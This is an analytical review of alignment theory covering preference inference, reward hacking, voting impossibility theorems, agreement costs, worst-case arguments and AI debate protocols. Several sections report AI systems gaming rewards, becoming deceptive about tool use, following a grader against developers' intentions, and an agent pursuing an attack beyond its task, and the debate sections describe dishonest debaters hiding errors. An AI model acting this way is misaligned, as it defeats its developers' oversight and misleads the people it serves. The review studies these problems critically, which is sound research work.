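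This ambiguity can lead to large losses. If an assistant serves the customer tea with probability q and juice otherwise, its expected loss is 2(1 − q) under the first account and 2q under the second. At least one of these is 1 or more, which is half the largest possible loss. Tom Everitt and colleagues proved more generally that whatever policy the assistant follows, there is some reward function under which it loses at least half of the maximum.

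When several theories fit the data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes the planner and the reward. Reversing both adds little more than two minus signs to the program, so the two accounts of the customer are almost equally simple. Some absurd accounts are about as simple as any account can be. One gives a reward of 1 to whatever the customer actually does, so it treats every mistake as what the customer wanted. It needs little more than a description of the behaviour, which every accurate account must also contain.

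A realistic account probably needs a longer program, because it also has to describe biases in detail. For example, experimenters have changed how much people would pay for goods by drawing their attention to irrelevant numbers. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a realistic account needs a longer program but do not prove it, and their results on simplicity assume a reasonable choice of programming language.

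The theorem assumes the observer knows exactly what the person would do in every situation, so the result does not depend on unlucky data, and more typical or noisier situations would not weaken it. It is general because it allows every conceivable planner, even one that seeks the worst outcome. An observer who rules out most planners can infer preferences.

The usual assumption is that people choose better options more often. In its standard form, the probability of choosing an option is proportional to e^R, where R is the option's reward. If a customer picks tea over coffee 88% of the time, the difference in reward is ln(0.88/0.12), or about 2. Under the reversed reward, the customer would pick coffee 88% of the time, so a few dozen choices would rule it out. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way to train chatbots on people's judgments, relies on a similar assumption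 to turn comparisons between answers into a reward.

The assumption fails when people repeatedly err in the same direction. Someone who keeps putting off the dentist, for example, would seem to prefer toothache to treatment. In 2015 Owain Evans and colleagues therefore inferred preferences together with specific biases, such as giving too much weight to immediate rewards. A later method starts by assuming that people choose better options more often, then adjusts its model of how they plan to fit systematic errors. Armstrong and Mindermann call this method a promising first try. Both methods make the theorem less of an obstacle, but they rely on assumptions that behaviour alone cannot confirm, so an observer who assumes the wrong biases can be confident in the wrong conclusion about what someone prefers.

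### Proxy rewards

Reinforcement learning trains a system towards behaviour that earns a high reward. Developers can rarely write down the true reward, so they use a proxy. In one example of what researchers call reward hacking, a boat in a racing game went round in circles collecting power-ups instead of following the course.

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe et al., 2022) calls a proxy hackable if some change of policy raises the expected proxy reward but lowers the expected true reward. In the paper's main example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and the true reward is 1 point for each. A proxy that gives 1 point each for the attic and the bedroom, and nothing for the kitchen, is unhackable if the robot has to choose a fixed set of rooms, because a set with a higher proxy reward than another never has a lower true reward.

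That changes if the robot may act at random. If it flips a coin to decide whether to clean only the attic or nothing, its expected reward is 0.5 on both measures. Cleaning only the kitchen earns a true reward of 1 but a proxy reward of 0. Switching from cleaning the kitchen to flipping the coin therefore raises the proxy reward and halves the true reward.

The theorem shows that this happens in every environment. If policies may act randomly, an unhackable proxy must rank all policies exactly as the true reward does, unless one of the two rewards is the same for every policy. The argument is simplest for policies that can flip a coin at the start and remember the result. Suppose the worst policy scores 0 and the best scores 1 on both measures, while a third policy has a true reward of 0.6 and a proxy reward of 0.4. A fair coin flip between the best and worst policies scores 0.5 on both. Replacing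 the third policy with this coin flip raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward. Any policy whose two scores differ leads to a similar conflict.

Restricting the policies can remove the conflict. Skalse and colleagues proved that, for any finite set of policies that do not all behave alike, every true reward has an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to it. Allowing only nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies is not enough, because those sets still contain continuous ranges of random policies. A trained network comes from a finite set, since its parameters have limited precision. But the theorem guarantees only that some unhackable proxy exists, and the developer may have chosen a different one.

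More importantly, the impossibility result doesn't measure how likely or harmful hacking is. A single pair of policies is enough to make a proxy hackable, even if training would never reach them or the loss of true reward is tiny. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that a hackable proxy may never lead to hacking in practice. In their example, a robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change along the way, even though a policy that did so would have low proxy reward and high true reward.

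### How much damage a flawed proxy can do

Later work concerns how far a system can safely depart from a base policy, such as a language model before RLHF. Developers commonly subtract from the reward a penalty based on the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of log(P/Q) over the new policy's outputs, where P is an output's probability under the new policy and Q is its probability under the base policy.

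Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, treat the proxy reward as the true utility plus an error. They found that the KL penalty's effect depends on the error's tail, meaning how quickly extreme errors become rare. Suppose one in 100,000 of a policy's outputs has an error of at least a million, which raises the average proxy reward by at least 10. The policy's KL divergence from the base policy is less than 0.0002 if errors above t have probability 1/t² under the base policy, but about 10 if they have probability e^(−t).

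With heavy-tailed errors like those in the first case, some policies can therefore earn an arbitrarily high proxy reward with almost no penalty while being no more useful than the base policy. If the errors and utility are light-tailed and independent, and utility has no upper limit, the best policy's true utility grows without limit as the penalty weakens. Kwa and colleagues admit that the errors and utility don't seem to be independent in practice.

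They also tested two open reward models and found no clear evidence of heavy tails in either. Rewards for 16,000 chatbot-written texts roughly followed a bell curve. They then searched for texts with unusually high rewards. Using the highest-scoring text 1% of the time would have raised the average reward by only about 0.02, with a KL divergence of 13. This suggests that the worst case did not apply to those models, but it might appear with a longer search or a different reward.

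Another option is to change the penalty. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) shows that a limit on Rényi divergence, which restricts extreme outputs more strongly, bounds the proxy reward for a class that includes some heavy-tailed rewards. That class excludes the 1/t² tail above, and a bound on the proxy reward does not ensure a high true reward.

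Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, start from the correlation r between the proxy and the true reward under the base policy. They proved that

true gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) χ²)),

where both gains are in standard deviations under the base policy. The chi-squared divergence, χ², measures how much more often the new policy reaches certain situations and actions than the base policy does. With r = 0.8, a proxy gain of 1 and χ² = 1.44, the true gain is at least 0.35. If χ² is 4, the bound is −0.25, so the policy could be worse than the base policy.

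They trained policies in five settings, including a language model and simulations of traffic, a pandemic and insulin treatment. The table gives the median true reward (higher is better) over five runs, with the best penalty strength in each case.

| Setting | Base policy | Proxy alone | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on situations and actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
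| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |
| Tomato-watering game | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |

Optimizing the proxy alone made every policy worse than its base policy. In the traffic simulation, for example, automated cars blocked the on-ramps to raise the average speed on the motorway. With the χ² penalty, every policy beat its base policy. However, Laidlaw and colleagues chose the best penalty strength using the true reward, which developers usually cannot see. For the language model, a larger reward model was used in place of the true reward.

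Evidence from more capable models shows that hacking happens, but not how far it spreads. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) studied a version of OpenAI's o3-mini that had learned to hack rewards on coding tasks. As training continued, the model became more deceptive about its use of tools, while a comparison model became less so. Yet it scored 0% on the study's main test of misalignment. Großmann cites a 2026 investigation of a hacking incident that involved OpenAI agents and the AI company Hugging Face. One agent noted that the attack was outside its task but continued because the task was otherwise impossible and other agents were doing the same. This behavior resembles reward hacking, but the incident does not show whether a flawed training reward caused it.

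### Voting cycles and Arrow's theorem

Even perfect knowledge of each person's preferences leaves the problem of combining them. The Marquis de Condorcet described the basic difficulty in 1785. Suppose three voters rank three options as follows:

| Voter | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Two of the three voters prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Majority preferences therefore form a cycle, so whichever option wins, most voters prefer another.

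In 1951 Kenneth Arrow proved a much broader result. With three or more options, no rule for turning individual rankings into a collective one can meet all four of these conditions:

- It gives a consistent ranking for every combination of individual rankings.
- If everyone prefers A to B, so does the group.
- The group's choice between A and B depends only on how each person ranks those two.
- No single person's preferences always decide the result.

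Majority voting on each pair fails the first condition. *The Non-Orientable Topology of Condorcet's Paradox* (2026) reports later proofs that Arrow's theorem generalizes Condorcet's paradox. Any rule that meets the other conditions produces a cycle for some combination of rankings.

Arrow's first condition demands success for every combination, however rare. If each of the six rankings of three options is equally likely, three voters have 6³ = 216 combinations. A cycle arises only if they hold the three rankings above, one each, or the three reverse rankings. The voters can hold each set in six ways, so 12 of the 216 combinations produce a cycle, or 5.6%. As the number of voters grows, the probability approaches

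1/4 − (3/(2π)) × arcsin(1/3) ≈ 8.8%.

Adding voters with random rankings makes cycles more common. But many real questions have a structure that prevents cycles. For example, if people are choosing a room temperature and each prefers options closer to their own favourite, majority preferences never form a cycle.

### When noise prevents cycles

*The Smoothed Possibility of Social Choice* (Xia, 2020) applies smoothed analysis to voting. An adversary chooses a probability distribution over rankings for each voter from a permitted set of distributions. Noise enters because each voter's ranking is then drawn independently from that voter's distribution. Each permitted distribution must give every ranking at least some small probability.

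Xia proved that the chance of a majority cycle shrinks exponentially as the number of voters grows if no mixture of the permitted distributions has such a cycle, counting ties as possible links. Otherwise, the adversary can keep the chance above a fixed level for infinitely many numbers of voters.

A shared leaning among voters is enough to make a majority cycle unlikely. Suppose every voter has at least a 55% chance of preferring A to B, B to C, and A to C. The probability of a cycle is at most about 0.2% with 1,001 voters and below 10^(−22) with 10,001.

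Suppose an adversary divides 999 voters equally among the three rankings in the table. Each voter keeps the assigned ranking with probability 70% and otherwise picks any possible ranking at random. On average, 62% of voters still support each link in the cycle. The chance that the cycle disappears is far below one in a billion because the disagreement is broad, whereas noise would remove a cycle that depended on a few votes.

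Xia describes the results as good news for frequent, low-stakes group decisions. That is right when voters share a tendency, but the theorem also covers many natural models in which cycles persist. If the noise treats all options alike and the adversary can choose any underlying ranking for each voter, a suitable mixture makes all rankings equally likely. Voters are then equally likely to prefer either option in any pair, so the probability of a cycle does not vanish.

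Noise helps more with a simpler impossibility, which concerns ties. If one voter prefers A and another prefers B, no rule can pick a single winner while treating both the voters and the options equally. Xia proved that such conflicts become rare as the number of voters grows, and found a better way to break ties. With three options, multiplying the number of voters by 100 makes violations at least about 1,000 times rarer under the new method, but may make them only ten times rarer under common methods.

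*Smoothed Analysis of Social Choice, Revisited* (2022) showed that noise is often too weak to get around such impossibilities and that existing cycles can survive with high probability. Noise does get around Arrow's theorem, but only because the theorem defines a dictator as a voter who gets their way in every possible case. A rule that follows one voter except in some extremely unlikely case therefore does not count as a dictatorship. The paper leaves open whether noise also gets around a version with a stricter ban on dictators.

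### Arrow-type theorems in alignment

Arrow's theorem applies to AI systems that combine rankings, but rankings leave out how strongly people feel. If people instead score the options on a shared scale, adding the scores always produces a consistent order, though people may use the scale differently or exaggerate. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) notes that researchers since Arrow have studied how to combine scores, approvals, grades and judgments as well as rankings.

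In *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, Eckersley (2019) accepts that Arrow's theorem may not apply to AI and relies instead on the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius's theorems about population ethics. By these theorems, any objective that ranks all possible populations must violate at least one strong moral intuition. For example, it may imply that a large enough population of people with lives barely worth living is better than a smaller, very happy one. The proofs describe a series of populations in which each seems better than the one before, yet the last seems worse than the first.

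Großmann cites this work as evidence that no single objective can satisfy every reasonable requirement. This is true of an objective that must rank every possible population, but many AI systems never have to make such comparisons. Eckersley replies that similar conflicts already occur on a smaller scale, as when a medical system weighs length of life against quality of life. More typical inputs would not resolve these conflicts, just as they would not help with the medical test discussed earlier.

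Eckersley proposes letting the objective leave some comparisons undecided. At least two comparisons in each cycle must be undecided. If A is better than B and B is better than C, leaving only A and C undecided does not help, because the first two comparisons already imply that A is better than C. Allowing undecided comparisons avoids the impossibility by weakening the goal, but the system still has to choose what to do when it meets one. It could ask a person, do nothing or choose at random, and Eckersley considers none of the available options ideal.

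*Representative Social Choice* (Qiu, 2024) assumes that the system sees only a random sample of people's opinions, which is closer to how developers train language models. For yes-or-no questions, choosing the permitted set of answers that agrees with the most sampled opinions comes close to the best choice for the whole population. The sample size needed grows roughly in proportion to the VC dimension of the permitted sets. With three or more options per question, no method can satisfy probabilistic versions of Arrow's conditions for every population.

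The yes-or-no result does not remove cycles. A model can treat the three pairs among A, B and C as separate yes-or-no questions, but if it has to rank the options consistently, it cannot follow all three majorities in Condorcet's example. Its best ranking agrees with two-thirds of voters on two pairs and one-third on the other, for an average of 56%. Following every majority would raise the average to 67% but produce a cycle.

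Qiu also identified when restrictions on the collective answers avoid the impossibility. In one example, a jury ranks acquittal, community service and prison for each defendant, and may not punish a small burglary more harshly than a large one. For the smaller burglary, moving a milder outcome up the ranking never breaks this rule, but moving a harsher one up might, so the rule favours one direction. The impossibility returns if the favoured directions for any question form a cycle, as they do for an unrelated defendant whose outcomes the jury can rank in any order. Arrow's theorem covers the extreme case where every ranking is allowed.

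### The cost of reaching agreement

People and AI systems could also try to resolve their differences by communicating. Robert Aumann proved that two rational agents must agree if they start from the same prior beliefs and each knows the other's current opinion. In *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, Nayebi (2025) asks how many messages agents must exchange to reach agreement when their prior beliefs differ.

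In this model, N agents consider M tasks, each with up to D possible states. They agree on a task if their estimates of its value, on a scale from 0 to 1, differ by at most ε, with probability above 1 − δ. Nayebi describes a method that achieves this with at most about

M N² D + M³ N⁷ / (ε² δ²)

messages, ignoring constants. Each exchange between agents who disagree lets at least one of them rule something out. Eventually their beliefs fit a common prior, and the remaining disagreement can be settled without further dependence on D.

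The table applies this bound to two agents and one task with ε = δ = 0.1, leaving out constants and factors that depend only on the number of agents. The second column uses an earlier result by Aaronson for agents who start with a common prior.

| Unknown yes-or-no facts in the task | Common prior | Different priors |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 11,000 |
| 20 | 1,000 | 1.1 million |
| 100 | 1,000 | 1.3 × 10^30 |

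Nayebi concludes that agreement is impractical when the number of states is exponential. But the last column is an upper bound for one method, and another method might need far fewer messages. The lower bound, which covers every method, is proportional to M N² log(1/ε) bits and does not depend on D. For one task and two agents at ε = 0.1, that is about 13 bits, ignoring constants.

The lower bound is also a worst-case result. In its hard example, each agent privately holds a random number, and all of them must estimate the total. The tasks are unrelated, so the bound grows in proportion to the number of tasks. Human preferences are probably easier to learn, since someone's views on one medical decision often help predict their views on another.

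The factor of N² appears to be a mistake, because the proof adds up the communication needed for every pair of agents even though one message can help many pairs. In the hard example, the agents could pass a running total along a chain and send the final sum back. That takes about 2N short messages, so the total communication grows only slightly faster than N.

Nayebi's upper bounds include further exponential factors when agents have limited computing power and exchange noisy messages. The favourable cases have few tasks, few relevant states, or a common prior. Nayebi considers a common prior unrealistic between people and AI systems, and even between two people. When agents do share a prior, they can report an estimate only as "high", "medium" or "low" without changing how the bound grows.

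## Whether a capable AI makes the worst case typical

Many of the optimistic results so far hold because nobody picks inputs precisely enough to make the problem hard. Engineers don't write formulas to slow a solver down, and random noise keeps an adversary from hitting the few linear programs that make the simplex method slow. Yao argues that highly capable AI systems remove this protection. Programmers accept Quicksort's slow worst case because it is fast on average, but a misaligned AI searches for whatever best serves its own objective instead of meeting situations at random. This search leads it to edge cases that its designers overlooked, so Yao considers every deployment effectively a worst case.

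A more capable AI can also do more damage when it fails. Yao borrows a rule from risk analysis, F × N^α ≤ k, where F is the highest acceptable frequency of an accident, N is the number of deaths it causes, and k and α are constants, with α at least 1. If α is 1, a system that could cause ten times as many deaths must fail a tenth as often. If it is also ten times better at finding situations in which it fails, its failure rate on random inputs must be a hundred times lower.

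The argument needs four premises:

1. Some inputs make the system fail.
2. Something searches for them, such as the system itself, a user or the training process.
3. The search can find them.
4. One failure is enough for a catastrophe.

### Failing inputs and what looks for them

To support the claim that failing inputs exist, Yao uses the theorem that, for any set of tests, some policy passes them all and fails elsewhere. But a developer wants to know about one particular policy, and verification programs have proved some small networks safe on every permitted input. For large systems, though, the claim that failing inputs exist is hard to deny. Even if a system with 800 bits of input failed on only one in 10^100 of its possible inputs, it would have more than 10^140 failing inputs. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) also describes a real case, in which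 limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks revealed new kinds of failure that existing tests had not caught.

Some users search for failures by trying to get harmful answers from chatbots. Whether the AI itself searches for them depends on its objective. Yao's argument assumes a system that is already misaligned, so it cannot show that alignment is impossible. It does explain why a small flaw in an objective could do more damage in a more capable system. Such flaws are likely because developers train on proxy rewards, and the theorems on reward hacking show that almost any proxy can go wrong in principle.

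In one early training run described in *Maco-RL* (2026), models exploited flaws in the scoring in 12.33% of all attempts at one set of coding tasks, and in 42.84% of the attempts that earned a reward. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, cites a benchmark on which DeepSeek-V3 exploited flaws in 0.6% of cases and R1-Zero, a related model with additional reinforcement learning, did so in 13.9%. The survey advises against pooling such rates because they depend heavily on the tasks and the setup.

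*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models follow the grader when it rewards something different from what users or developers want. Apollo Research, working with OpenAI, trained models on synthetic documents to change their beliefs about what the grader rewards, then recorded whether the models followed it. Intermediate versions of OpenAI's o3, from a training run without safety training, often followed the grader, and did so more as training continued. Apollo concludes that reinforcement learning can produce models that act against their developers' intentions when they expect a higher reward for it.

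Developers look for these flaws too. The Maco-RL team removed the ones it identified, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes giving no reward for solutions that a separate AI judge classified as successful cheating. Training can also improve behaviour. *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) found that rewarding beneficial traits in realistic scenarios led to gains on dozens of benchmarks, and that these gains persisted under adversarial pressure. But *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) found that training a model to have a good character did not prevent reward hacking on coding tasks.

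It is unclear whether reward hacking is declining as models improve. *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers' own reports on recent frontier models describe reward hacking, and that it has become more varied and sophisticated as models have improved. In December, however, *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covered a report that OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks.

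Models do find flaws in their scoring during training, but the documented flaws were fairly easy to find. Reinforcement learning can reward only what a model tries. If each attempt has a one-in-a-billion chance of finding a particular flaw, a million attempts have only about a 0.1% chance of finding it.

### What a limited search can find

A more capable searcher is more likely to find an input that makes a system fail. Suppose a system fails on one input in a billion, and a searcher can examine k random inputs and recognize any that would cause a failure. The searcher's chance of finding at least one is 1 − (1 − 10^(−9))^k.

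| Inputs examined | Chance of finding a failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in a billion |
| 1,000 | 1 in a million |
| 1 million | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 billion | 63% |

An adversary that chooses among k random inputs is at most k times as likely to pick any particular input as a single random draw would be. The smoothed adversary in online learning faced the same limit, with σ = 1/k. For this kind of search, an adversary with limited computing power is therefore no stronger than one with limited precision. Greater capability makes the worst case more likely gradually, and the adversary approaches the worst-case one only as k becomes very large. A developer who knew k could compensate by reducing the failure rate on random inputs by a factor of k.

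Real searchers rarely sample blindly, because some failures provide clues. Suppose a system fails only when its input contains one particular 100-bit string. At a billion guesses a second, a blind search would take about 20 trillion years on average. If the system's response showed how many bits of each guess were right, a searcher could change one bit at a time and find the string in at most 101 tries. Yao also points out that AI systems can change their surroundings and so create situations outside any test distribution, and then no fixed k describes the search.

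Finding a failing input can also be infeasible in a stricter sense. *On the computational complexity of finding hard tautologies* (2012) assumes that an exponentially hard one-way permutation exists, meaning a one-way function that never gives two inputs the same output. Under that assumption, some algorithms have errors that no deterministic polynomial-time procedure can always find.

Other theorems favour the searcher. *An Atypical Survey of Typical-Case Heuristic Algorithms* (2012) reviews results showing that no fast method can be right on almost all inputs of an NP-hard problem, unless NP has surprisingly fast algorithms or the polynomial hierarchy collapses. "Almost all" is a strict standard here, so the errors could still be a tiny share of inputs. *Report on Generic Case Complexity* (2007) describes Nancy Lynch's theorem that, for every decision problem outside P, a set of inputs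 can be constructed on which any given algorithm is fast in only finitely many cases. The theorem does not guarantee that anyone can produce those inputs quickly, and Lynch asked whether a practical construction exists for particular problems.

Yao's argument about cryptographically hidden traps faces a difficulty, because a trap that responds only to a secret key would be as well hidden from an efficient attacker without the key as from developers. The adversarial argument works only if the AI can find failures that developers can't, which is possible if it has more computing power or knows something they don't. Their tasks also differ, since developers have to rule out every failure and the AI needs to find only one.

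An input that nobody can find today may still matter. *low vs high stakes alignment*, a set of notes on alignment researcher Paul Christiano's work, describes a hypothetical system that causes a catastrophe only when given a solution to a hard satisfiability formula. Christiano would count this as a flaw even if the testers could not solve the formula. That is sensible, because whoever wrote the formula may have started from a solution and could use it to trigger the catastrophe.

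### One error in a billion

A system that makes 1,000 decisions a second at Yao's tolerable error rate of 10^(−9) makes an error about every 11.6 days. Yao calls each such error a catastrophic failure.

Whether errors are independent affects their timing but not the average. If they are independent, the chance of a year without any is about one in 50 trillion. If they come in bursts of 1,000, perhaps because the same situation recurs until someone fixes the system, a burst occurs about every 32 years and 97% of years have no errors.

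Dependence can also make a system much less safe than it looks. Suppose an error gets through only when two safeguards both fail, and each fails on one decision in 100,000. If they fail independently, an error gets through once in 10 billion decisions, which is every 116 days at the same speed. If the second safeguard fails on 1% of the decisions where the first fails, an error gets through every 2.8 hours. A searcher can create this dependence by looking for inputs that defeat both safeguards.

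The other assumption conflicts with Yao's own definitions, which count any action that does some harm as an error, but only harm above a critical threshold as a catastrophe. The calculation therefore gives the frequency of errors. The frequency of catastrophes also depends on what share of errors cause harm above that threshold.

| Share of errors that are catastrophic | Average time between catastrophes |
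|---|---|
| All | 11.6 days |
| 1 in 1,000 | 32 years |
| 1 in a million | 32,000 years |

These figures are for one system. A million copies with the rate in the last row would together again cause a catastrophe every 11.6 days on average. The share could also rise if an optimizer gains from the most harmful actions.

Many failures leave time to respond. After the failures in its long-running model, OpenAI paused access, built new tests, added monitoring of the model's whole course of action, and restored limited access. Another proposal, described in the notes on Christiano's work, is a fast detector that stops potential catastrophes and is allowed a few false alarms. Yao replies that commercial aviation needed a century of learning from fatal crashes to reach about one failure in a million, and that nobody can learn this way from an existential disaster. This reply is strong where a single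 action could cause irreversible harm on that scale, but few of the thousand decisions a system makes each second could do so.

### Worst-case design as a research method

Christiano proposes designing alignment methods for the worst case without assuming that the worst case is likely. In *My research methodology*, he looks for a training method that is competitive with ordinary ones and that he cannot plausibly imagine leading to "egregious misalignment", meaning an AI that strategically deceives people and resists correction. He proposes a method, looks for a story in which it fails, changes the method, and repeats.

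One of Christiano's examples is an AI that predicts videos of what its plans would lead to and chooses plans whose videos people rate highly. The AI may understand the world better than the raters, so a plan could look good on video and turn out badly. He considers this pretty likely to happen eventually, though far from certain, and he treats its plausibility as enough reason to look for a better method.

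A failure story also has to hold up when examined. Another method he considers trains an AI to explain its data in terms people understand. In his first failure story, the AI predicted everything by simulating individual atoms, so it never had to learn how atoms relate to anything people care about. He then noticed a contradiction, since the computer running the AI would have to simulate itself in full detail. But the problem returned when he replaced the atomic simulation with a simpler model that was still unfamiliar to people.

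Christiano gives several practical reasons for working this way. Inventing one failure story is often easier than predicting how a trained network will behave, so he can test ideas quickly. He can also use simple, extreme cases, because a good method should handle them too. And a method that survives many such stories is more likely to work on future AI systems whose design nobody yet knows.

None of this predicts disaster. He gave himself a 25–50% chance of finding a strategy with no plausible failure story. He also saw perhaps a 50% chance that no big theoretical insights were coming and only experiments mattered. On the podcast AXRP (2021), he guessed that the risk of failing to align AI made the future 10% or 20% worse in expectation. He thought the loss would be close to 100% if failure were certain and as bad as possible.

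Many people told Christiano that the task is impossible because any method must fail under some conditions. He replies that theoretical problems surprisingly often have either a solution or a clear explanation of why none exists. If all his methods failed, he would try to combine the failure stories into an explanation of why alignment might be impossible and what extra assumptions would make it possible. He still lists feasibility among his biggest concerns.

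Others object that real networks don't learn anything as simple as the systems in Christiano's stories. He doubts that a method would succeed on complicated reasoning if it fails on simple reasoning, since he knows of no proposal that relies on complexity to work. This is a reasonable way to choose research problems, but it does not establish that a method that fails in a toy case will also fail in a trained network.

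Another difficulty is that "plausible" has no exact definition. Nobody can write down every detail of a story about the world, as an algorithm designer can for a network on which an algorithm is slow. Christiano, who does not expect a literal proof of safety, points out that cryptographers also began with informal stories about how someone might learn a secret and gradually turned them into definitions.

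In the comments on the essay, readers disagreed about which designs should count as normal. One argued that optimizing for almost anything produces egregious misalignment by default. Another answered that most possible bridge designs would collapse, but the bridges people build rarely do. The first replied that this is because people know how to design a bridge that stands, and nobody yet knows how to do the same for AI. The bridge comparison rightly distinguishes possible systems from the ones people build, but it gives no reason to think that engineers already know how to build aligned AI.

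### Stable arguments in AI debate

Research on AI debate shows how a carefully chosen assumption can replace a worst-case requirement. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018 as a way to supervise systems whose work is too complex to check directly. Two AI systems argue about an answer and break the dispute into smaller claims until a person can judge one of them. *Debate update* reports experiments with human debaters, which found that a dishonest debater can often construct an argument with a fatal error that is very hard to locate.

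*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a large number that is the product of two secret primes. A dishonest debater claims that the number is prime, divides the possible factors into ten ranges, and claims that each range contains no factor. A quick test shows that the number is not prime, so both debaters know that at least one of the ten range claims is false. To find out which, they would have to factor the number.

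In their protocol, one debater, the prover, splits a claim into subclaims, and the other, the estimator, gives the probability that each is true. The prover then picks a subclaim, says whether its probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues there. Suppose one of ten subclaims is false and neither debater knows which. The estimator can give each a 90% chance of being true. Whichever subclaim the prover picks, the estimate is probably off by only 10 percentage points, and after another round of the same kind, it is probably off by only one point. The prover's reward depends on the size of the estimator's error, so the prover earns almost nothing by hiding a flaw.

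An estimator could also use low probabilities to defeat an honest argument, so the proof that honest provers win assumes the argument is stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer has at most an ε chance of being changed, the conclusion has at most a ρε chance of changing. Suppose two-thirds of studies support a drug and the majority decides. Overturning the conclusion requires a quarter of the supporting studies to be wrong. If that quarter were chosen at random, each supporting study would have a 25% chance of being wrong and the conclusion would certainly change, so ρ is 4.

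| Argument | Smallest possible ρ |
|---|---|
| Two-thirds of studies support the conclusion | 4 |
| 50 of 99 studies support the conclusion | 50 |
| A proof with 1,000 steps, all of them necessary | 1,000 |

A protocol that accepted every correct argument would have to handle the unstable ones in the lower rows. This protocol may reject a correct answer if the prover can support it only with an unstable argument. Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) explain in *Prover-Estimator Debate* that the protocol needs stability to be useful but not to be safe, because an honest estimator can defeat a dishonest prover on average without it. An early version of the proof defined stability in a way that made the main theorem wrong, and the July 2026 version uses a corrected definition.

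The estimator's guarantee holds only on average over a distribution of questions, so Yao's objection still applies to the exceptions. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) provides a guarantee for every question that has stable arguments. In its protocol, the second debater either shows that an argument is too unstable or challenges a randomly chosen subclaim. Suppose someone claims that two-thirds of studies support a conclusion, when no more than half do. At least a quarter of the studies cited in support must then be misdescribed, so a random challenge has at least a 25% chance of finding one. With three levels of argument and the same 25% minimum at each (ρ = 4), a single debate has at least a 1-in-64 chance of exposing a false claim, and about 300 debates raise the chance to 99%. If each claim had 99 subclaims, checking them all would take nearly a million judgments.

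Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do substantially better on the same question if it treats human judgment as a black box that it can only query for answers. Handling less stable arguments with the same resources would therefore require assumptions about how people judge.

It is still unknown whether real questions have stable arguments. Brown-Cohen and Irving proved that questions have them when enough independent evidence supports the truth, but judges may not be able to tell whether evidence is independent. Beth Barnes, who introduced the problem of hidden errors, commented that the 2025 protocol does not solve the original examples. When another reader asked what happens if human judges share a systematic bias, Irving replied that this is a big issue because biased judgments could make even a check of every subclaim unsafe.

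The 2025 protocol also assumes that the two debaters have similar knowledge and abilities, as two copies of one model would. Irving acknowledges that a stronger prover could use arguments its opponent cannot refute.
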